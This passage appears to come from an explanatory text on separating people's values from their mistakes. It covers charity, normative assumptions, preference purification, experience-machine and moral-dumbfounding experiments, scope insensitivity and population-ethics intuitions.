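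Both philosophers also relied on a principle of charity. Roughly, we should interpret people so that most of their beliefs are reasonable given their experience, their desires make sense, and their actions are a sensible way to satisfy those desires. This principle rules out the interpretation that Tom hates everything he does, because hardly anyone could make sense of such a life. It also favours his friends' explanation over the explanation that he wants to get wet only on Mondays.

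Charity adds a standard of what it is reasonable to want, which we can't get by observing people. This causes little trouble with umbrellas because nearly everyone shares the standard. In the footbridge case, though, a utilitarian may think it charitable to say that the woman cares about saving lives and has been misled by a reflex, while a Kantian may prefer to say that she refuses to use a man as an obstacle. Each credits her with the values he thinks a sensible person would have, so charity can't be independent evidence about which of them is right.

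### Stating the assumptions openly

Armstrong and Mindermann think we need normative assumptions to tell values apart from mistakes. These are assumptions about people's goals or their rationality that observation can't establish. They compare this to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about when somebody is irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Stating the assumptions would let others examine them.

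For example, we might assume that a person is probably mistaken if she acts in haste and regrets it whenever she is calm. This assumption explains Tom's Mondays well. It may also settle the footbridge case for a woman who always regrets her refusal, but not for one who calmly stands by it. As the handout on Rawls's method suggested, some people judge serious wrongs better when they are angry than when they are calm. They would reject the assumption, and observing the woman further would not show that they were wrong to reject it.

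### Values held for the sake of other values

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues that researchers who describe a person's values with a single function lose information about that person. Suppose Miriam values being vaccinated against flu because she values not having flu. A utility function can assign a number to each, but it can't record that she values vaccination as a way to avoid flu. An observer who sees her get the vaccine and concludes that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself has misunderstood her, and can't infer that she would welcome another way to avoid flu.

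De Font-Reaulx instead calculates the value of an outcome from its intrinsic value and the difference it makes to other outcomes:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's expected impact on the other outcomes she cares about.

Suppose Miriam gives flu a value of −100 and no flu a value of 0, and believes that the vaccine reduces her risk from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. The vaccine's impact is (−100 × 0.1) − (−100 × 0.3) = 20. If she learned that she was already immune, the impact would be 0, and she would have no reason to want the vaccine.

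This structure helps us predict values that people have never shown in their behaviour. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health. He thinks we can similarly predict that people would want to avoid an unprecedented catastrophe. That seems right for a catastrophe that would destroy nearly everything people care about. The structure is less helpful with Parfit's populations, where having more lives means each life is worse, and we don't know how the person weighs number against quality.

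The distinction also clarifies when a rule misfires. If the woman on the footbridge objects to pushing people only because it usually leads to needless deaths, her objection has no basis when pushing would save lives. If she objects to pushing in itself, she is expressing a value. To find out which is true, we could try to convince her that none of the usual harms will follow, then ask whether she still objects. But an objection that persists may be only a habit, since Hare expected to feel guilty about lying to the border guards even though he was sure he should lie. A person can also adopt a rule as a means to something else and come to value it for its own sake.

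The proposal also assumes some rationality, since it infers Miriam's goals by supposing that she pursues them sensibly. De Font-Reaulx adds information about a person's other values and beliefs to make these inferences more reliable. If Ben hates anchovies and picks up a tin of them, he probably thought it was tuna. But de Font-Reaulx leaves open what a helper should do when someone wants to smoke only because he believes it is harmless. The helper could respect what the smoker wants now or what he would want if he knew the truth, and knowing how his values are connected isn't enough to determine which.

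### Setting aside suspect choices

Economists face the same problem when they try to judge what is good for people from inconsistent choices. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack to eat a week later. They were more likely to choose something unhealthy if asked in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, than if asked after lunch. Suppose a worker would choose an apple if asked after lunch but a Mars bar if asked in the late afternoon. An economist who wants to respect her choices has to decide what to do about the conflict.

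Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, begin by accepting it. They distinguish the objects a person chooses between from ancillary conditions, such as the time of the choice or the way someone presents the options. Roughly, they rank object A above object B only if the person never chooses B when A is available. The worker sometimes chooses one snack and sometimes the other, so they rank neither above the other. They say their method doesn't require economists to take a stand on whether people have true utility functions.

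To rank more options, Bernheim and Rangel propose setting aside choices made when the person misunderstood what was on offer. Suppose a man chooses x when he hears the options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, we should respect his choice of x. Similarly, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Bernheim and Rangel call a choice a mistake if it was made in such a suspect situation and conflicts with the person's choices in other situations. Evidence from psychology and neuroscience can show that a situation is suspect, for instance by showing that the person's attention or memory failed.

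This definition is clear and modest, and it gives the right answer about the pedestrians. But it doesn't count a woman as mistaken if she understands exactly what will happen on the footbridge and still won't push. It also doesn't settle conflicts between choices that people make with full understanding. Some economists trust what a person chooses in advance, when temptation is far away, and others trust what she chooses at the time, when she can feel what the reward is like. Bernheim and Rangel say that patterns of choice can't resolve this disagreement. If we ask her which choice should count, her answer is just another choice, and we would then have to ask whether that one should count.

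They also need to separate features of the object from ancillary conditions, and they suggest asking whether a feature would change if somebody else made the decision. A car is red whoever chooses it, so its color belongs to the object, whereas "chosen by me today" is an ancillary condition. By this test, the fact that the woman would be killing the man herself looks like an ancillary condition, although many people think it is the most important fact about the case. The test is meant for economists who assess a person's welfare, and we would need another assumption to use it to learn about her moral values.

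### The inner rational agent

Other, more ambitious economists treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct the consistent preferences behind them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that it assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. Psychologists have not found such an agent.

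A household that pays more than it needs to for identical electricity is plainly making a mistake, because everyone can agree that the lower price is better. But in an experiment with coffee mugs, students who already owned a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Ownership doesn't seem a good reason for such a large difference, yet we have no way to tell whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

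To tell values from mistakes, Thaler and Sunstein would ask what people would choose if their reasoning and self-control had no limits. Infante and colleagues test this approach by imagining Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise like Joe. He knows how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If nothing he knows determines how to weigh health against enjoyment, he can take whichever catches his eye without making a reasoning error. His choices may then depend on the display as much as Joe's do.

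One reply is that the inner agent is the slow, reflective part of the mind, which many psychologists distinguish from the fast, automatic part. Infante and colleagues point out that the reflective part evolved later, apparently to help the automatic part with difficult problems. We have no reason to assume the reflective part can rank every option by itself.

Defenders of purification also deny that they need an inner agent. Suppose a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it and regrets every binge. We can say that she would prefer to avoid them if her preferences were consistent, without imagining a second person inside her. This is a good reply when nearly all her attitudes agree. But there is often more than one way to make a person's preferences consistent, as with Savage's choices, and then the defender needs a further reason to call one of the resulting sets of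 preferences the person's own. Infante and colleagues acknowledge in *On the Econ within* (2016), their reply to Hausman, that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

Infante and colleagues' argument applies to only part of Bernheim and Rangel's proposal, which allows some options to remain unranked. It applies more clearly to a method that Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker designed for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but his answers don't fit expected utility theory. The method estimates how much he overweights or underweights probabilities and corrects for this. Applied to Allais's gambles, it would treat the common choices as misjudgments of the odds. But as Infante and colleagues observe, people know the odds because the experimenter has just told them. They care more about the step from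 99 to 100 per cent than about the step from 10 to 11 per cent, which isn't a false belief.

Infante and colleagues suggest understanding such methods more modestly, as what they call regularisation. An economist who models where unemployed people live may have to give each of them one home address, although some have two and others have none. The economist would not claim to have discovered where a homeless man really lives. Similarly, the doctor, who has to choose a treatment, can fit a consistent utility function to her patient's answers without claiming that he had it all along.

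## What people respond to in extreme hypotheticals

Nobody can separate a person's values from her mistakes just by watching what she does. But experimenters can rule out some of the causes of her reaction to a case by changing its details and asking again. If a woman recoils from Nozick's experience machine, for example, there are four main explanations, and they lead us to expect different things when the details change.

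- She may value something the machine would take away, such as contact with reality. If so, she should still object after we remove her other reasons for refusing.
- She may be misapplying a heuristic, such as "don't give up what you have for something strange". Her answer should then change when the same rule favours the machine, and she may disown the rule once she notices it.
- She may not believe the stipulations, meaning the details that readers have to take as given. If she suspects that the machine will break down, people who don't share her suspicion should object less.
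- She may not grasp the quantities. This hardly matters with one person in one machine, but it could matter with trillions of people. Her reaction should then stay about the same when the numbers become a thousand times larger, and change if we can make them vivid.

Several of these can be true at once, so the experiments mostly tell us how much of a reaction each one explains.

### Learning that you are already in the machine

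In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's case. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, apologises for a mix-up and tells you that your brain has been in an experience machine all along and your life has been a computer program. You can stay connected or return to reality. De Brigard gave this scenario to three groups of 24 undergraduates who had never studied philosophy.

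| What the students heard about their real life | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

For comparison, Dan Weijers gave Nozick's original case to 79 students, and 66 of them (84 per cent) chose reality (*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 2013). De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they have, whether or not it is real. Status quo bias is psychologists' term for an irrational preference for keeping things as they are.

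If this bias were the whole explanation, about 84 per cent of De Brigard's participants should have stayed in the machine, matching the share who chose reality in Weijers's study. Only the prison group came close, and they had another good reason to stay. We can roughly estimate the bias by assuming that it adds the same number of percentage points, s, to whichever option is the present state. Let b be the percentage who would choose reality if neither option were the present state.

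1. In Nozick's version, reality is the present state, so b + s = 84.
2. In De Brigard's version with no description, the machine is the present state, so b − s = 54.
3. Therefore b = 69 and s = 15.

On these figures, attachment to the present state accounts for 15 of the 84 points. The estimate is crude, because the two experiments used different students and different stories. With only 24 people in a group, a result of 54 per cent is compatible with a true figure from about 35 to 72 per cent.

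### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it. In his version, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other and won't remember choosing. Weijers asked about 80 students what would be best for Boris, and 54.5 per cent chose the machine.

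Weijers also tested intermediate versions. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, divides the shift of about 40 points between Nozick's case and this one as follows:

- 16 points came from reducing irrelevant factors, such as doubts about whether the machine works.
- 12 points came from choosing for a stranger instead of for oneself.
- 12 points came from dividing the stranger's past equally between reality and the machine.

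An earlier comparison of the last two versions, with 217 students, also found a difference of about 12 points. Only this last change isolates attachment to the present state, though people may also be less attached to a stranger's life than to their own. So attachment explains at least 12 of the 84 points by which students originally favoured reality, and perhaps as many as 24, which is between a seventh and a little over a quarter of the refusals. On Weijers's later figures, then, status quo bias does not explain most of the refusals, although he had earlier called it the best explanation of the usual choice in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*.

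Attachment to one's present life may also be reasonable. Basil Smith pointed out in 2011 that anyone who leaves De Brigard's machine loses every relationship they have. Weijers tested how much relationships matter by surveying American adults online. In a version close to Nozick's, 42 per cent of 140 people said it would be best for them to enter the machine. Another 101 people read that all their friends and relatives had already entered machines of their own and would be out of reach either way, and 68 per cent of them said they should enter. Some of what looked like a preference for reality was therefore a preference for the company of particular people, which is not a bias.

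De Brigard (2025) maintains his view in *Reality Doesn't Matter*. He adds aversion to risk as another possible influence and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

### Reasons that the case rules out

When Weijers asked students to explain their choices, 34 per cent of those who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that contradicted a stipulation, such as a worry that the machine might malfunction. Another 9 per cent disliked having to come out every two years, as people do in the 1974 version. Nozick removed this detail in 1989 by making the choice last for life.

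If we discard the answers of everyone who rejected a stipulation, about 44 of the 66 students who refused remain, along with the 13 who accepted. About 77 per cent of the remaining students refused, so this kind of disbelief can't explain most of the result.

However, the reasons people give for a choice may not be what caused it. In his interview with Voorhoeve, Kahneman describes people who open a window at a signal because a hypnotist told them to. Asked why, they say something like "the room felt warm". Similarly, a student who mentions a malfunction may be explaining a reluctance that had another cause, and one who mentions reality may have been worried about a malfunction.

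Training in philosophy doesn't help much. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Guido Löhr compared philosophers with other people. Among those who preferred reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others ignored a stipulation or imagined something that the case didn't include. One philosopher wrote that he couldn't ignore his husband and son. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions of the case. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 77 per cent said they would not enter the experience machine and 13 per cent that they would.

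The technology may also put people off. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill, the share of people who accepted rose from 29 to 53 per cent. But someone who takes the pill still sees the real world and talks to real people, and only feels better about them. People who refuse the machine but take the pill may therefore be objecting to the illusion, as Nozick thought, rather than to the technology.

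### When both lives are equally pleasant

Boris would have had much more fun in the machine. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that a student who chose it for him might care about reality but care more about pleasure. De Brigard's results fit this suggestion, since far more people preferred the machine to prison than to a life of luxury in Monaco.

Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way and both lives would be new to him. Of 81 people, 73 said he should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or still thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

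The survey did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what someone who cares only about pleasure should say. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 said in their explanation that the choice made no difference, and that most said reality matters in itself. People with no preference should also have split about evenly between the two boxes.

Another difficulty is that Boris lost nothing by choosing reality. If both lives are equally pleasant, even someone who is 99 per cent sure that only pleasure matters has reason to choose reality, because of the remaining 1 per cent of doubt. Weijers calls this the "freebie problem". Rowland's result is good evidence that people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much.

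Attachment to the present and disbelief therefore explain many of the refusals, but a preference for reality remains when researchers reduce both. For many people, a large gain in pleasure outweighs this preference. Its strength may also vary with a person's circumstances. Weijers found that people who were depressed or interested in virtual reality were more willing to enter, though he warned that he had tested many variables without correcting for how many he tested.

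### The siblings who did no harm

In the late 1990s, the moral psychologist Jonathan Haidt used a different kind of extreme case, a story that removes the usual reasons for condemning incest. Julie and Mark, a sister and brother, are travelling in France during their college holidays and decide to have sex. Julie is already taking the contraceptive pill, and Mark also uses a condom. They both enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it secret, which makes them feel closer.

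Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed about thirty students at the University of Virginia for *Moral Dumbfounding* (2000), and about 80 per cent condemned the siblings. When students mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the siblings had used contraception and had suffered no emotional damage. Many ran out of reasons but still insisted that what the siblings did was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, and took it as evidence that people often judge by feeling and look for reasons afterwards. If he is right, the disgust resembles a misfiring heuristic, because it normally keeps people away from a real danger that is absent here.

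Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman questioned this in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). Many of the people they asked did not believe that the siblings would come to no harm. Someone who expects the affair to damage the siblings' relationship has a good reason to disapprove, even if an interviewer won't accept it. Others thought that incest is wrong whether or not it hurts anyone. When the researchers excluded everyone who had either reason, almost nobody fitted the definition of dumbfounding.

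A person can also believe that the story ended well and still object to the risk. Railton, who regards intuitions as a product of learning, imagines a brother and sister who play Russian roulette for fun. Neither gets hurt, and they feel closer afterwards. They still shouldn't have done it, and their good luck doesn't make it irrational to think so. Julie and Mark couldn't have known that their night together would turn out well either.

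Cillian McHugh and colleagues have since defended a modest version of Haidt's claim. In *Searching for Moral Dumbfounding* (2017), they found people who admitted having no reason for their verdict or could only repeat that the act was wrong. In a 2020 study, they argued that Royzman and his colleagues had been too quick to credit people with reasons, because someone may agree on a questionnaire that harmful acts are wrong without having used that principle to judge the siblings. Many people who endorsed the principle didn't mention it when explaining their verdict, or didn't apply it to boxing, where people often get hurt. A further study in 2023 found dumbfounding in samples from outside the West.

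Three of the explanations apply here, each to different people. Disbelief explains why people who expect harm condemn the siblings. Others condemn them because they value a rule against incest for its own sake. The misfiring heuristic is the best explanation only for people who accept that there was no harm or serious risk, hold no such rule, and still condemn the siblings. Researchers disagree about how many people that is, mainly because they disagree about when someone counts as having a reason.

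### Probabilities that people supply themselves

People also disbelieve stories that aren't about sex. In *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (2018), Arseny Ryazanov and colleagues ran seven studies with 968 people, using moral dilemmas such as the trolley problem that stated what would happen if the person acted. When asked how likely those results really were, many participants gave their own estimates instead of the stated outcome, and these estimates influenced their moral judgements.

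In the footbridge case, for example, people are told that the man's body will stop the trolley. Suppose a woman doubts this and gives it a probability p. By her estimate, pushing him saves an average of 5p people and kills one. Even if she cares only about the number of deaths, she should push only if 5p is greater than 1, which means p must be above 20 per cent. She may have no such doubts about the switch, since people know that switches move trolleys between tracks.

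When someone approves of throwing the switch but not of pushing the man, the difference may come partly from her beliefs about how likely each action is to work. Philosophers compare the two cases to find out whether she objects to using people as a means, but the cases differ in this probability as well as in the moral factor. Kamm's method of comparing many cases doesn't remove the problem, because each new case may also differ in this probability.

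Researchers can address this by measuring these estimates and comparing people whose estimates match. Ryazanov and colleagues present probability as one influence among others, so an objection to using people could still explain the footbridge reaction. But researchers can't measure the strength of that objection until they have accounted for the probability estimates.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

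After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, economists argued about whether surveys could measure what the public would pay to protect wildlife that most people will never see. The best-known experiment on quantity came out of this dispute. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), William Desvousges and colleagues, whose work Exxon funded, tested such a survey by asking people what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in waste oil ponds. Separate groups read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

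We can express this as an elasticity, the power e for which payment grows in proportion to Nᵉ when N is the number of birds. If people paid a fixed amount per bird, e would be 1. Between the smallest number and the largest, N rose by a factor of 100 and payment by a factor of 1.1, so

e = ln 1.1 / ln 100 ≈ 0.02.

Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade suggested in 1999 that when people are asked what they would pay to save birds from oil, they picture one exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers and offer an amount that reflects how strongly they feel about it. They picture the same bird however many are at risk, so the offer hardly changes. People fail to grasp the number of birds, or at least to use it.

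Critics offered other explanations. The respondents, recruited in shopping malls, filled in the questionnaire themselves and may not have taken much care. The questionnaire also described the three numbers as much less than 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent and about 2 per cent of the bird population. To someone who cares mainly about the survival of the species, those are all small threats. We also shouldn't expect offers to rise a hundredfold, because few households could pay $8,000 for nets. In a 1997 review, the economist Richard Carson, a defender of such surveys, listed around thirty studies in which people offered more money for more of a good. These studies disprove complete insensitivity, but offers that increase with the number of animals can still increase far too little to reflect a constant concern for each one.

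Drawing more attention to the individuals doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a technique called unit asking, people first say what they would give to help one person, and then what they would give for the whole group. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2023) extended this by raising the number of people in steps. In four studies with just over 2,000 people, the technique produced larger donations, but people still did not offer more for larger groups.

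People sometimes value options more sensibly when they compare them side by side. In *Less Is Better* (1998), Christopher Hsee asked people to value a set of 24 intact dishes, a larger set with the same dishes plus seven more intact ones and nine broken ones, or both. Among people who saw only one set, those shown the smaller one offered more, but people who saw both offered slightly more for the larger one, which is at least as useful.

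Kahneman thinks it matters for ethics that moral philosophers nearly always compare cases, whereas people in ordinary life meet problems one at a time, because the two approaches can produce different judgements. He and his colleagues found that people punish a shocking business fraud heavily when they consider it alone, because they compare it with other frauds. If they also consider a case of bodily injury, the fraud seems less serious. Kahneman told Voorhoeve that comparing cases gives people a better chance of being consistent, but that the comparison may mean nothing to those who face only one of the cases. We therefore can't assume that the philosopher's answer expresses everyone's values.

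### Broome on very large numbers

In *Weighing Lives* (2004), John Broome argues that we have no reason to trust anybody's intuitions about very large numbers of people, even those of excellent philosophers. People formed their moral intuitions by dealing with the few others they meet in ordinary life, and nobody can picture tens of billions. Broome compares this with building bridges. People who laid logs across streams could judge by eye whether a log was strong enough, because they had long experience with wood. Engineers who began to cross wide rivers with steel had to calculate, and the correct answers often looked wrong. The cables of a suspension bridge, for example, seem far too thin.

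Broome thinks we should work out a theory from cases we understand and then accept what it implies about billions of people. His argument gives us a reason to discount our reactions to torture and dust specks and to Parfit's enormous population.

The comparison with bridges has a weak point. Engineers trust their calculations because bridges built on bad ones fall down, but no moral theory about trillions of people has been tested that way. If we can't use intuition to judge whether the theory holds at that scale, our only evidence is its success in small cases, and theories that give the same answers there may give different ones in large cases.

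People can also have a view about a large number without picturing it. A child can know that no number of even numbers will add up to an odd number. In *Intuitions about Large Number Cases* (2013), Theron Pummer considers the claim that no number of very mild pains, each felt by a different person, could be worse than two years of torture for one. He argues that this claim has some intuitive support that doesn't depend on grasping large numbers. Someone may believe, for instance, that tiny harms to different people don't combine into a serious one. She would then give the same answer for a million people as for a trillion because her principle implies it, not because she can't tell the numbers apart.

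A person whose reaction doesn't change with the numbers may be failing to take them into account, or may hold a principle that makes them irrelevant. To choose between these explanations, we can ask whether the person holds such a principle. Few people would say that the number of drowning birds is irrelevant, so if they offer about the same amount of money to save many birds as to save a few, they are probably failing to take the number into account. With torture and dust specks, both explanations remain possible.

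### How people compare populations

*Population Ethical Intuitions* (2022), by Lucius Caviola and colleagues, reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. Most participants thought creating a new person was good if that person would be happy and bad if they would be unhappy, rather than neutral in both cases. They also thought a population needs more happy people than unhappy ones to be good overall, so they gave suffering more weight than happiness.

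Participants cared about both the total welfare of a population and its average, even though these can conflict. In some cases they preferred to add suffering people to an already miserable world, as long as the newcomers suffered less than everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people have a welfare of −100 and we add another 1,000 at −80 without affecting the first group. The average rises from −100 to −90, but the total falls from −100,000 to −180,000.

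When the researchers prompted participants to reflect, their preference for a better total became stronger. This suggests that part of the concern for the average is a heuristic. People may judge a population by its typical member, much as they judged Hsee's dishes by the typical dish. But reflection only reduced the concern for the average, so some of it may be a real value, or the participants may not have reflected enough.

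These results matter for the Repugnant Conclusion because Parfit's enormous population has higher total wellbeing but lower average wellbeing than the small one. A person who cares about both measures can't rank the populations until she decides how to combine them. Her horror at the enormous population may come from a concern for the average that she would keep on reflection, or from picturing one drab life and ignoring how many people would have it.

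In 2021 nearly thirty philosophers and economists published a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They agreed that implying the conclusion doesn't by itself make a theory inadequate, and that avoiding it should no longer be the central aim of population ethics. Not all of them accept the total view, and their reasons for agreeing differ. Some distrust intuitions about such cases. Others give more weight to proofs that no theory can satisfy every condition people find compelling.

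Dean Spears and Mark Budolfson supplied a related reason in *Repugnant Conclusions* (2021). They showed that many theories designed to avoid the conclusion have very similar implications once some other people already exist. The average view is an example. Suppose ten billion people have a welfare of −100, and we can add one of two groups without affecting them:

- One billion people at 100. The total is then −900 billion for 11 billion people, an average of about −82.
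- One trillion people at 0.1. The total is again −900 billion, but for 1,010 billion people, an average of about −0.9.

The average view therefore recommends adding a trillion lives barely worth living instead of a billion excellent ones. Someone who adopted that view to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion will probably find this recommendation just as bad.

We can't learn what causes the reaction from a joint statement, and specialists may have lost a correct intuition after years of working with a theory. But the signatories have thought about the case far longer than any experimental participant, and they don't think the reaction is strong enough to decide between theories. People may react this way because they care how well each person lives or because they fail to grasp the numbers, and no experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations.

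### What a reaction has to survive

These experiments suggest a test for whether a reaction to an extreme case is evidence of a value. The reaction should persist when people believe the stipulations, when the framing is reversed, and when the quantities are vivid.

To apply the first condition, researchers have to ask people whether they believe that the machine works or that the siblings came to no harm. They can then look separately at those who do. If hardly anyone accepts a stipulation, researchers may be able to use a more believable case instead. In a 1994 example by Shelly Kagan, a businessman is happy only because his family and colleagues deceive him into thinking they love and respect him. This raises much the same question as the machine but involves no new technology.

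Reversing the framing means describing the same results in another way or starting from the opposite situation. Many people's choices in Kahneman and Tversky's public health problem fail this condition, because they reverse when the wording changes from lives saved to lives lost. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a version for changes of degree in *The Reversal Test* (2006). If someone thinks increasing some quantity would be bad, Bostrom and Ord ask whether reducing it would be good. Someone who objects to both has to explain why the present amount is best. She may have a reason, such as the disruption any change would cause, but if she has none, she is probably just attached to what she is used to.

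The condition about quantities is the hardest to meet, since nobody can vividly imagine a trillion people. Researchers can use a smaller case instead. Ten people with excellent lives and a thousand with barely good ones are easy to imagine, and someone who prefers the first group isn't confused by the size of the second. But Parfit's conclusion is that some number of barely good lives would be better, and she can consistently accept this while denying that a thousand is enough. Her preference in the small case can therefore show that she cares about how well individuals live, but not that no number of barely good lives would outweigh this for her.

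A reaction can also partly pass the test. People refuse the experience machine much less often as researchers remove distractions from the scenario, and the refusals that remain are evidence that people value reality, though less than the original refusals suggested. A person whose reaction fails the test may still hold the value for reasons unrelated to that reaction.

An intuition that survives argument isn't necessarily a value, either. Kahneman gives an example of an intuition that gave way to argument. Canadians in a survey thought it was immoral to charge drivers more for insurance for living in an area with many accidents. But they agreed that premiums should match a driver's accident risk, and that where someone lives affects that risk, so Kahneman thought people could learn to see their first reaction as mistaken. He doesn't expect his reaction to the footbridge case to change in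 this way. He can find no sensible rule behind it and thinks physical force is morally irrelevant, yet he still finds pushing the man deeply repugnant. A utilitarian would call that reaction a stubborn heuristic, while someone who believes people must never use one another in this way would call it a value. Kahneman keeps both the reaction and his doubts about it, and accepts that his position is inconsistent.
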